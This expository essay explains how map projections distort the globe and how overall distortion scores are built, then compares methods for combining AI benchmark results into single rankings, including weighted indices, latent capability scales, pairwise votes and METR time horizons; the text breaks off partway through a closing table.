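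They define flexion and skewness by imagining a truck that drives straight ahead on the globe, along a great circle, at a constant speed. On a perfect map, its image would also move in a straight line at a constant speed, but on a real map the image usually accelerates. The part of the acceleration at right angles to the image's motion makes it turn, and the part along its motion changes its speed. Dividing these parts by the image's speed gives the flexion and the skewness, respectively, with distance on the globe measured in radians. Flexion is therefore the angle the image turns for each radian the truck travels, and skewness is the proportional change in the image's speed per radian.

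The polar stereographic projection, for example, draws the equator as a circle around the pole. A truck that drives once around the equator covers 360° on the globe while its image turns through 360° on the map, so the flexion along the equator is 1. The flexion along a meridian is zero because meridians are straight lines on the map.

On the Mercator projection, a truck at latitude φ whose heading is θ degrees from north has

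flexion = sin θ tan φ and skewness = cos θ tan φ.

At 60° north, tan φ is about 1.73. If a truck sets out due east from there and drives straight for 100 km, its path on the map turns right by about 1.6°. If it drives 100 km due north instead, it appears to speed up by about 2.8% on the map. The indicatrix at the starting point is a circle and shows neither effect.

The effects are easy to see over longer distances. The US–Canada border west of Minnesota follows the 49th parallel, which is a straight line on a Mercator map. The shortest route between its two ends lies entirely in Canada, about 90 km north of the border at the midpoint. Goldberg and Gott describe the United States as bent downward on the map like a frown. The country is also lopsided because the scale factor increases toward the north, so the geographical center of the 48 adjoining states, in Kansas, appears in the lower half.

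Goldberg and Gott propose their own indicatrix to show these errors. They draw a circle with a radius of 12° on the globe, add the north–south and east–west great circles through its center, and project the whole figure. A perfect map would show a circle with a straight, centered cross. On a Mercator map at 60° north, the northern arm of the cross is about 46% longer than the southern one. The east–west line is an arc whose direction changes by about 40° from end to end, which a reader could measure with a protractor. Dividing this change by the 24° that the line covers on the globe gives an average flexion of about 1.65.

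Goldberg and Gott suggest that their figures could almost replace Tissot's ellipses, since the outlines have roughly the same shape and size. The match is close where distortion changes slowly. Jung's egg-shaped circles show that it can fail near the poles, where distortion would vary even more across a 12° circle.

A mapmaker can move these errors or trade one for another. On the Mercator projection, flexion and skewness are both zero in every direction at points on the equator. Rotating the globe before projecting it can put any great circle in the equator's place. Goldberg and Gott remove the frown by doing this with the east–west great circle through the center of the United States. The gnomonic projection has no flexion anywhere, because it shows every great circle as a straight line, but it has skewness and cannot show more than half the globe. Goldberg and Gott know of no projection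 that has zero skewness everywhere.

Flexion and skewness depend on how the metric tensor changes from one point to the next, so an ellipse at one point cannot show them. Curvature also depends on the tensor's second derivatives, so removing both errors at a point still does not make the map exact around it. On a Mercator map with a scale factor of 1 along the equator, the scale factor is about 1.00015 at 1° latitude and 1.015 at 10°, so the error is about a hundred times as large at ten times the distance.

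## Judging a whole map: overall distortion scores and the choice of purpose

Tissot's ellipse describes distortion at one point, but someone choosing a map for a classroom wall has to judge the whole map. Cartographers have tried to do this with a single number since at least 1861, when the British astronomer George Airy squared a map's errors in shape and area and weighted them equally. In 2008 Goldberg and Gott measured six kinds of error, including flexion (bending) and skewness (lopsidedness), on 27 maps and showed how to add them up into one score.

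### Six errors and one score

For each projection, Goldberg and Gott picked 30,000 random points on the globe and a random direction at each. They sampled evenly across the globe rather than the map because the Mercator projection enlarges the polar regions without limit, so almost all the points in an even sample of a Mercator map would be near the poles.

The table shows how each error is computed, where a and b are the longer and shorter semi-axes of Tissot's ellipse. A root mean square is the square root of the average of the squared values. The figures come from *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel* (Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei, 2021). National Geographic uses the Winkel tripel projection for world maps, and its designer aimed to keep errors of shape, area and distance all low. The disc is a new kind of map with a hemisphere on each side.

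| Error | Calculation | Equirectangular | Mercator | Winkel tripel | Two-sided disc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropy (I) | Root mean square of ln(a/b) | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.239 |
| Area (A) | Root mean square of the difference between ln(ab) and its average | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.129 |
| Flexion (F) | Average flexion, ignoring its sign | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.462 |
| Skewness (S) | Average skewness, ignoring its sign | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.062 |
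| Distances (D) | Root mean square of ln(map distance/true distance) for random pairs of points | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.374 | 0.086 |
| Boundary cuts (B) | Length of the cuts in degrees, divided by 720 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score | Sum of the six squared, normalized errors | 6 | 8.308 | 4.563 | 0.881 |

The logarithms make doubling a distance as bad as halving it. They also make a fourfold error twice as bad as a twofold one, which seems right, since it amounts to making the twofold error twice. Flexion needs its sign removed because straight routes bend in opposite directions in the northern and southern halves of a Mercator map, so a plain average would be zero.

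The boundary term, B, penalizes maps for separating neighbors. Most world maps cut the globe from pole to pole along one meridian, usually in the Pacific. That cut is 180° long, so B is 0.25, which is also the chance that the shortest route between two random places crosses it.

Goldberg and Gott then normalize the errors, since a unit of flexion and a unit of distance error have nothing to do with each other. They divide each error by the equirectangular map's value, square the result, and add:

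score = (I/0.51)² + (A/0.41)² + (F/0.64)² + (S/0.60)² + (D/0.449)² + (B/0.25)².

The equirectangular map therefore scores 6, a globe scores 0, and lower is better. Area alone contributes 4.2 of the Mercator projection's 8.3 points.

The two papers define area error differently. In 2021, Gott and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the average area of the ellipses, not with the average logarithm. The Mercator projection's error would be infinite under that definition, because a complete Mercator map is infinitely tall. The 2008 formula gives the published value of 0.84.

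### How much depends on the weights

Giving the six terms equal weight does not make the score neutral, because the divisors also act as weights. Goldberg and Gott based the divisors on the equirectangular map because an earlier scoring scheme had used it, though there is no special reason to treat that map as the standard. Gott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this choice.

The choice of which map's errors to divide by matters for their paper's main comparison of ordinary, one-sided maps. They propose a new projection, the Gott–Wagner, which scores 4.497 and narrowly beats the Winkel tripel's 4.563. If they had divided by the Winkel tripel's errors instead, the Winkel tripel would have scored 6 and the Gott–Wagner about 6.9.

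Changing the weights directly has larger effects. The next table shows the scores of five projections, recalculated from the published errors, first with area left out and then with area counted six times. The Lagrange projection is conformal, like the Mercator, and Eckert IV is equal-area.

| Projection | Equal weights | Area left out | Area counted six times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gott–Wagner | 4.50 | 3.89 | 7.52 |
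| Winkel tripel | 4.56 | 4.28 | 6.00 |
| Eckert IV | 5.85 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| Lagrange | 6.56 | 3.39 | 22.40 |
| Mercator | 8.31 | 4.11 | 29.32 |

A different projection ranks first in each column. When area doesn't count, the Lagrange projection rises from fourth to first, and the Mercator projection moves ahead of the Winkel tripel.

I wouldn't be fair to the score to conclude that it can show anything at all, though.

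The Mercator projection ranks above the Winkel tripel only if area error counts less than about 4% as much as each of the other errors, and few people choosing a general world map care that little about area. The order of the top two changes much more easily. Counting area error about 21% more than the other errors is enough to put the Winkel tripel back in first place.

Which errors to count is also a choice. Goldberg and Gott included boundary cuts because otherwise a terrible map would get the best score. That map slices the globe into many narrow strips and arranges them like the petals of a sunflower. Each petal is so nearly flat that errors in shape, area, flexion and skewness almost vanish. Stretching the edges of the petals to fill the gaps removes the cuts but makes the skewness enormous. Goldberg and Gott therefore already had some idea of which maps were bad, and they checked the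 score against it.

Gott and colleagues say they tried only one version of the Gott–Wagner projection, to avoid "teaching to the test", or tuning the map to the score. A search through thousands of versions would probably have found a lower distortion score, but part of the improvement would have come from exploiting the score's weights.

### A map with two sides

The disc map avoids most of these arguments about weights. It shows the northern and southern hemispheres as two circles, each centered on its pole, glued back to back like the two sides of a phonograph record. Each side uses the azimuthal equidistant projection, so lengths along every meridian are correct. The equator runs around the rim, where the map stretches east–west lengths by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57.

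Gott and colleagues measure the distance between places on opposite sides of the map by stretching a string over the rim. If the scale is set so that the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate are equal in percentage terms, no distance is wrong by more than 22.2%. The Winkel tripel has no such limit, because places a few kilometers apart across its Pacific cut appear at opposite ends of the map.

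The disc beats the Winkel tripel on all six errors, so it wins under any set of positive weights, whatever the divisor.

A map's distortion score can improve without any change to the drawing. Old atlases often showed the two hemispheres as circles side by side, and in 2008 Goldberg and Gott measured such a pair, using Lambert's azimuthal equal-area projection. Its errors give a score of about 6.1, slightly worse than the equirectangular map's. Gluing the same two circles back to back lowers the score to 1.24. Four points of the improvement come from eliminating the cut, since the surface now continues over the rim, and the rest comes from shorter distances between the hemispheres.

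The gain is real for someone holding the disc, but it comes from allowing a map to have two sides. Gauss's theorem still applies to each side, so both are distorted. Gott and colleagues explain that all of the globe's curvature has moved to the rim.

They also consider the objection that nobody can see the whole disc at once. They reply that nobody can see the whole of a globe at once either, and a globe must count as a perfect map of itself. That is a good reason to leave visibility out of a measure of likeness to the globe, but a weaker reason to prefer the disc, since people often buy a flat map to see everything together. Africa is an awkward case because the equator crosses it, so the polar version of the disc folds it over the rim.

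### What a score leaves out

A second version of the disc, which uses the conformal stereographic projection, shows more clearly why a low score can't settle the choice. Its total is 1.714, against 8.308 for the Mercator projection. Both have no isotropy error, and the disc has less error on the other five measures, so no set of weights on these six errors can put the Mercator projection ahead.

Yet a sailor steering by compass would be right to choose the Mercator. It shows every constant compass course as a straight line, which can be drawn with a ruler, while on the stereographic disc most such courses are spirals. None of the six errors measures whether compass courses are straight, so the overall score doesn't include the property the sailor needs.

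The score does include area, the error that matters for comparing the sizes of countries, as one of its six errors, but low skewness or a shorter cut can offset wrong areas. The Winkel tripel's area error of 0.22 means that areas are typically off by a factor of about 1.25 relative to the map's average. That is tolerable on a general wall map, but low skewness doesn't help a reader compare Norway with the Republic of the Congo. That reader needs an equal-area map, and the other errors matter only in choosing among equal-area maps.

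One such map is Equal Earth, which Bojan Šavrič, Tom Patterson and Bernhard Jenny designed in 2018. According to Esri, a mapping-software company, they wanted an equal-area map that looked like the popular Robinson projection, and found the existing ones unattractive. They blended two older equal-area projections, one of them Eckert IV. Equal Earth still distorts shapes. At the equator, Tissot's ellipse is about 1.35 times as tall as it is wide, so central Africa has the right area but looks too tall and thin.

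### The "Correct the Map" resolution

On September 4, 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted the "Correct the Map" resolution by 164 votes to 1, with 6 abstentions. Togo introduced it on behalf of the African states. The United States voted against it, and Estonia, Georgia, Lithuania, Moldova, Serbia and Ukraine abstained. Some accounts number the resolution 80/297, but 80/307 is probably right, since *Africa and the World Map* (Political Geography Now, 2026) links to the adopted text under that number and *The World Behind the Map* (Mahalingam, 2026) also uses it.

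The central request is conditional. The Assembly encourages governments, schools and international organizations to use Equal Earth and other equal-area methods for continents "where their sizes are critical", as quoted by Matador Network. In another passage, quoted by DW, it calls Equal Earth "a relevant option" for this purpose.

Aletihad (2026) reports that the Assembly also wants schools to teach the principles of mapmaking critically and UN agencies to develop better standards with the African Union. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Assembly urges the large digital map providers to discuss the matter with governments and adopt more accurate maps.

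The resolution isn't binding and doesn't ban the Mercator projection. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, welcomed an explicit provision that leaves established navigation practice unchanged, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript, which speech-recognition software produced.

Xinhua's *UN adopts resolution in favor of Equal Earth cartographic projection* (2026) reports that the Assembly attributes cognitive, educational, cultural, geopolitical and socioeconomic effects to the distorted sizes of continents. A United Nations news report quotes the Assembly's description of the correction as "cognitive justice and memorial reparation". Geometry is enough to calculate how much the Mercator projection enlarges Greenland, but showing that such distortion affects people's beliefs, let alone economies, would require other evidence.

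Togo's foreign minister, Robert Dussey, made both sorts of argument. He said that maps guide education and shape how generations see the world, and that the usual maps had symbolically diminished Africa. But he also told the Assembly that the draft condemned no projection, "not even the Mercator projection", and imposed none.

The American representative objected to the language of reparations and cognitive justice, complained that the Assembly was debating sixteenth-century map projections instead of genuine problems of peace and prosperity, and said that such resolutions were damaging the UN's credibility. The United Kingdom voted in favor, but said that it did not regard old map projections as a historical injustice for the UN to redress.

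The European Union was concerned about borders. Its *EU Explanation of Vote* (2026) supported a more accurate picture of the continents' sizes for education, but stated that the resolution had no bearing on sovereignty or frontiers and endorsed no particular website, including equal-earth.com. That site offers a political wall map, by one of the projection's inventors, that colors Crimea differently from the rest of Ukraine. Ukraine and Serbia supported the aim of correcting the continents' sizes but abstained, both citing the Equal Earth political maps.

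India's objection addressed the cartographic question most directly. Puri (2026), in *UNGA Resolution under Agenda 13 “Correct the Map*, explained that India supported equal-area projections where the aim is to preserve relative sizes, but did not endorse Equal Earth or any other specific one. This seems the soundest position, because that aim requires an equal-area map but doesn't determine which one looks best, and the Assembly had no special expertise to decide that.

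### What the press got wrong

Many reports misstated what the Assembly decided. ABC News reported in its headline that the Assembly had endorsed "a new world map". Aris (2026), in *Ukraine abstains as the UN adopts a world map*, wrote that the text commits the UN to replacing the Mercator projection with Equal Earth, but the text is nonbinding and recommends equal-area projections in general.

Political Geography Now, a website about borders and mapmaking, attributes much of the confusion to mixing up a map with a projection. A projection fixes the outlines and sizes of the continents, and a mapmaker can then add any borders, colors and names. The two were easy to confuse because "Equal Earth" is the name of both the projection and a series of wall maps. The Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv protests new UN map separating Crimea from Ukraine* is an example, since the UN had issued no such map. Ukraine's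 worry was still reasonable, because people who follow the recommendation may well download the ready-made map.

The UN had not been using a Mercator world map before then, either. The map on its flag is a polar azimuthal equidistant one, the same projection as on each side of the disc but extended into the southern hemisphere. If anything, it exaggerates Africa's size. Relative to areas at the North Pole, it enlarges areas at Africa's southern tip about 2.7 times, while Greenland keeps almost its true size.

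Equal-area maps are not new either. The Inquirer notes that Boston's public schools began buying maps on the Peters projection in 2017, and Gott and colleagues describe that projection as a rediscovery of one James Gall published in 1885.

### Whether disclosure helps readers

Mapmakers usually disclose a projection by printing its name in the margin. A cartographer can use the name to look up the formula and work out the distortion anywhere on the map, but most other readers learn nothing about Greenland's size from the word "Mercator". A note that land at 60° north appears four times as large as an equal area at the equator would help them more, because they could use it to correct a particular comparison.

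Captions for the public often mention only what a projection preserves. The Kyiv Independent's caption to an Equal Earth map says the map preserves the relative sizes of countries but doesn't mention shapes. Headlines can make the same omission, as in The National's *UN votes to adopt new map showing Africa's true size* (2026).

Gott and colleagues are harsher on the American designer Buckminster Fuller, who presented his Dymaxion map in *Life* magazine in 1943 as better than any before it. They accuse him of concealing its greatest flaw, its cuts. Laid flat, the map has 660° of them, which alone would add about 13.4 to its score, more than the Mercator projection's total. In Fuller's defense, the map came with instructions for folding it into a solid, which closes the cuts.

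A picture can show distortion to readers who would skip a technical note or don't know the word "conformal". The *Oxford Hammond Atlas of the World* (1993) used a face drawn on the globe, with a straight mouth and eyes made of concentric circles. In Goldberg and Gott's description, the Mercator projection bends the mouth into a smile and keeps the eyes round, but their circles no longer share a center. The gnomonic projection keeps the mouth straight but distorts the shape of the eyes. However, the atlas was also promoting its own projections, and the face looked better on those.

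There is less evidence about what readers take from maps than the UN debate might suggest. Patterson, one of Equal Earth's designers, said in an interview quoted in WNYC's *The U.N. backs a new world map* that students taught with a Mercator map would have "a completely warped view" of countries' sizes. GoGeomatics' *From Mercator to Equal Earth* asserts that the public often doesn't know about the trade-offs, but gives no data. Neither is a measurement of how much the Mercator projection misleads people, and without one it is hard to judge how much a printed warning would help.

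The vote gives some reason for doubt. The resolution plainly acknowledges that no projection can reproduce the globe perfectly and that each suits different purposes, but many headlines still announced a correct new map. The Philippines pointed out that the Equal Earth website carries disclaimers about contentious borders, but these did not satisfy Ukraine. People who copy only the map can easily leave the disclaimers out.

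Google used a Mercator-based map for more than a decade, but since 2018 it has shown desktop users a globe when they zoom out. The Mercator projection's area errors do little harm on a map of a town, because it enlarges everything there almost equally. On a world map, they make Greenland look too large compared with land nearer the equator. The globe removes that misleading comparison, so users don't need a warning about it. A globe on a flat screen is still a projection and squeezes the land near its edge, but users can turn it to bring that land to the center.

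## How many benchmark results become one number

Goldberg and Gott scored maps by adding up six errors, and the result depended partly on what they divided each error by. People who rank AI models have to make similar choices. Some average the test scores. Others infer a hidden ability from the scores, count votes between pairs of answers, or estimate how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do. These methods produce numbers in different units, so a comparison that makes sense on one scale can be meaningless on another.

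### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, which multiplies each benchmark score by its weight and adds up the results. The weights for version 5.0.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* are very different from those Artificial Analysis (2026) published on June 16 for version 4.1.

| Category in v5.0.1 | Benchmark | Weight in v4.1 | Weight in v5.0.1 |
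| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | – | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | – | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode (changes to open-source software) | – | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench (work by typed commands) | 16% | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work by typed commands) | – | 15% |
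| Science | CritPt (research problems in physics) | 6% | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 12% | 15% |
| General | Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 12% | 10% |
| Dropped | GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 20% | – |
| Dropped | τ³-Bench Banking (customer service at a bank) | 14% | – |
| Dropped | SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | – |
| Dropped | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 6% | – |
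| Dropped | AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | – |

Only four of the current benchmarks had a counterpart in June, and at least three of those four have changed since. The other five carry 55% of the weight, so scores from the two versions measure mostly different tasks.

Much of this turnover is maintenance. In June, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the best models' scores had become too close to tell the models apart. In September, it replaced the banking test and moved to a newer Terminal-Bench. The earlier move to version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. AI models also grade many of the answers, and when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded these graders in August, scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not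 changed.

Weights set the exchange rate between benchmarks. In version 5.0.1, a model can make up for a 5-point deficit on FrontierCode with a 15-point lead on AutomationBench-AA, because both differences are worth 0.75 points on the index. But a benchmark's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. A benchmark with a 5% weight can separate models by 2 points on the index if their scores range from 20 to 60, while one with a 15% weight can separate them by only 0.6 points if their scores range from 40 to 44.

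AA-Briefcase reports Elo ratings rather than percentages, so Artificial Analysis has to convert them before averaging. The ratings come from AI judges comparing pairs of submissions. Elo is a scale borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000, treating anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A lead of 100 Elo points then adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that, so the divisor is in effect a second weight, as it was in the score for maps.

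The company also freezes a model's Elo rating when the model joins the index, though the published rating may change later. Raschka points out that the official total can therefore differ from an average of the displayed category scores. The difference is negligible for Mistral Large 4, whose four category scores average 26.05, compared with an official total of 26.0.

AA-Omniscience results show that two models can tie under one formula but not under another. Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor tied on the benchmark's own combined score, although the newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The index instead weights accuracy at 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, at 5%. With the figures given earlier, the same answers give the older model a small lead on this benchmark's contribution to the index, 8.36 points to 8.09.

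### Other ways to average

Suppose one model scores 90, 90 and 30 on three benchmarks and another scores 70 on all of them. Their ordinary means are equal, but two other common formulas give the second model a higher score.

| Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90, 90, 30 | 70 | 62.4 | 30 |
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. Equal percentage gains raise it equally, so raising the 30 to 33 helps the uneven model as much as raising one of its 90s to 99. In the ordinary mean, the gain from 90 to 99 counts three times as much. A score of zero on any benchmark makes the geometric mean zero, which is harsh if the benchmark is obscure.

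The geometric mean is also less sensitive to units. If the testers rescale the third benchmark so that a score of 70 becomes 100, the uneven model's 30 becomes 42.9. The ordinary means, which were tied, become 74.3 for the uneven model and 80 for the other. The geometric means both rise by the same factor, so their ranking cannot change.

Taking the minimum counts only the worst result, which suits a job in which one failure ruins everything. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule within benchmarks. An attempt at a GDP.pdf task succeeds only if the answer meets every criterion, of about 13 per task. In the index, however, a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another.

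None of these formulas is the correct one in general. The original tie between the two models depends on equal weights. On the ordinary mean, the uneven model wins if the third benchmark counts for less than a third of the total and loses if it counts for more. All three formulas agree when one model beats another on every benchmark, provided no score is zero.

### A scale inferred from the scores

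An ordinary average works only if every model takes every test, which rarely happens over several years. Old models score almost nothing on new benchmarks, and testers learn little from giving a new model an old, easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

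The paper's data came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, but there were only 1,324, or about 19%. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. To fill the gaps, they assumed that every score follows one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

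The paper puts GPT-4 at C = 1.60 and GPT-5 at C = 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% and 88%. If the difficulty were 4, the predictions would be about 0.1% and 2%, so the test would hardly separate the two models.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Nobody sets the benchmarks' weights by hand. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one link the two tests, which lets the method compare models that have no test in common. A benchmark is most informative about models that score near the middle of its range, because the curve is steepest there. A small gain in capability moves the score about five times as much at 50% as at 95%.

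The data do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged, so neither affects the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes values for water's freezing and boiling points.

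It would be wrong to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because different anchors would give a different percentage. But the ratio between two gaps is the same whatever the anchors are. On the paper's figures, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it would also be about halfway on the public scale if the underlying estimates were the same. In practice, Epoch AI refits all the estimates as new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it.

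Epoch AI says that its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the assumed curve. If we replaced every C and D with e^C and e^D and changed the formula to match, it would predict exactly the same scores, but equal steps would become unequal. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so claims that progress is exponential or has hit a wall lack a proper scale. That seems right for gradual trends, but smoothly stretching the scale would not remove a sudden bend in the trend or change the order of the models.

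The biggest simplification in Ho and colleagues' formula is the assumption that a single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, which they acknowledge "is of course not the case". They chose the formula for its simplicity. Any special strength or weakness ends up in the residual, the gap between the actual and predicted scores. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

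A high index value doesn't guarantee adequate work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index.

### Votes between pairs of answers

Nobody can write an answer key for helpfulness or good style. LMArena, a website that ranks language models, relies on votes instead. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe how the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a quality score θ and assumes that

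chance that x beats y = σ(θ_x − θ_y).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index, with the opponent in place of the benchmark. Again, only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The site picks the scores that make the votes it received most likely. It shows some pairs more often because they reduce uncertainty more, and it compensates by giving more weight to each vote on a rarely shown pair.

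The formula lets the site predict results for pairs of models that voters haven't compared. Suppose model A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, and the formula multiplies them, so A should beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. If A wins only 60% of votes against C, no set of scores can fit all three results. The published scores would be a compromise among them, and a reader couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

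Haghtalab and colleagues show that a ranking can also hide how preferences vary within a population. Their example has six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. A second population consists of ten equal groups with more varied tastes, and everyone's favorite is a, b or c. For any pair of models, 60% of people in each population prefer the alphabetically earlier one, so both populations produce the same Bradley–Terry ranking of a, b, c, d, e, f.

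In the varied population, someone who tries the top three models will find a personal favorite among them, but in the divided population, those three are the models that 40% of people like least. The percentage of votes for each pair doesn't show which preferences belong to the same people, so this difference is lost before anybody fits a curve.

The paper's proposed remedy is to rank models so that only a limited share of users prefers some model outside the top group to every model in it. For a top group of three, the ideal limit is one third. In the divided population, 40% prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds that limit. The new method can guarantee only a looser limit, and it needs several votes from each user. In tests based on LMArena data, it represented large minorities better than the Bradley–Terry ranking did.

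### Mean win rate

Testers can also count wins without asking for votes. On each benchmark, a model's win rate is the share of other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all benchmarks. HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University, has ranked models this way.

Mean win rate removes the problem of units because it uses only the order of the models on each benchmark. It also ignores margins, so a lead of 90 to 89 counts as much as a lead of 90 to 30.

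The model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 beats its even rival on two benchmarks out of three, so its mean win rate is 67% against 33%. If the testers add two weaker models, with scores of 60, 60, 50 and 50, 50, 40, the uneven model still beats every other model on two benchmarks and none on the third, so it stays at 67%. The even model beats both weaker models on all three benchmarks and rises to 78%, which puts it first. The original two models swap places even though neither has changed, because a mean win rate depends on which other models the testers include. This is one of several well-known paradoxes of combining rankings.

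Unlike a simple win rate, the Bradley–Terry model gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It can also rank models when some pairs have never been compared, whereas a simple win rate is misleading if some models have faced only weak opponents.

### Task length as a measure of ability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed a measure with an easily understood unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person does, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

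METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if it has no reliable time. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

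The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. This is again the formula of Epoch AI's index, but here the difficulty of a task comes from human working time, so the result is in hours. Epoch AI instead infers difficulty from the scores of AI models.

A success rate of 50% is low for practical work, but much easier to measure than a high one. If a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, with natural logarithms, its odds of success are h/t, the horizon divided by the time the task takes a person. It succeeds 80% of the time, at odds of 4 to 1, on 30-minute tasks, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 73 seconds. METR publishes 80% horizons, but says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

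A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows which of these groups a job resembles can predict whether GPT-5 will complete it far better than the horizon alone allows.

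By early 2026, the test was becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

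Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes these tasks as about a working week long, though 27 hours seems short for that. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR also tested some work that requires judgment, such as designing an evaluation that its own staff could use. None of the AI-designed evaluations was good enough, and a time horizon for checkable tasks doesn't reflect that failure.

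### How far to trust the hours

As with an index, changing the tasks changes the results. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, the horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Changes that large can alter the trend as well as individual values.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. If the recorded times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, since multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double. The doubling time might still be affected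 if METR had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

Even when the doubling time is reliable, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

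How fast progress appears depends on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady growth on the index is therefore exponential growth in time horizon, for the same models over the same period. Hours of human work have a natural zero, so we can meaningfully say that one model's horizon is twice as long as another's, but that doesn't mean the model is twice as capable.

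The table lists what a reader can and cannot learn from each kind of number.

| Construction | What goes in | What it keeps | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | A score for each model on every benchmark | The lead of a model that is ahead on every benchmark | Which benchmarks produced the total |
| Latent scale (Epoch Capabilities Index) | An incomplete table of scores | An estimated order, even for models with no test in common, and the relative size of gaps if the assumed curve is right | Special strengths and weaknesses |
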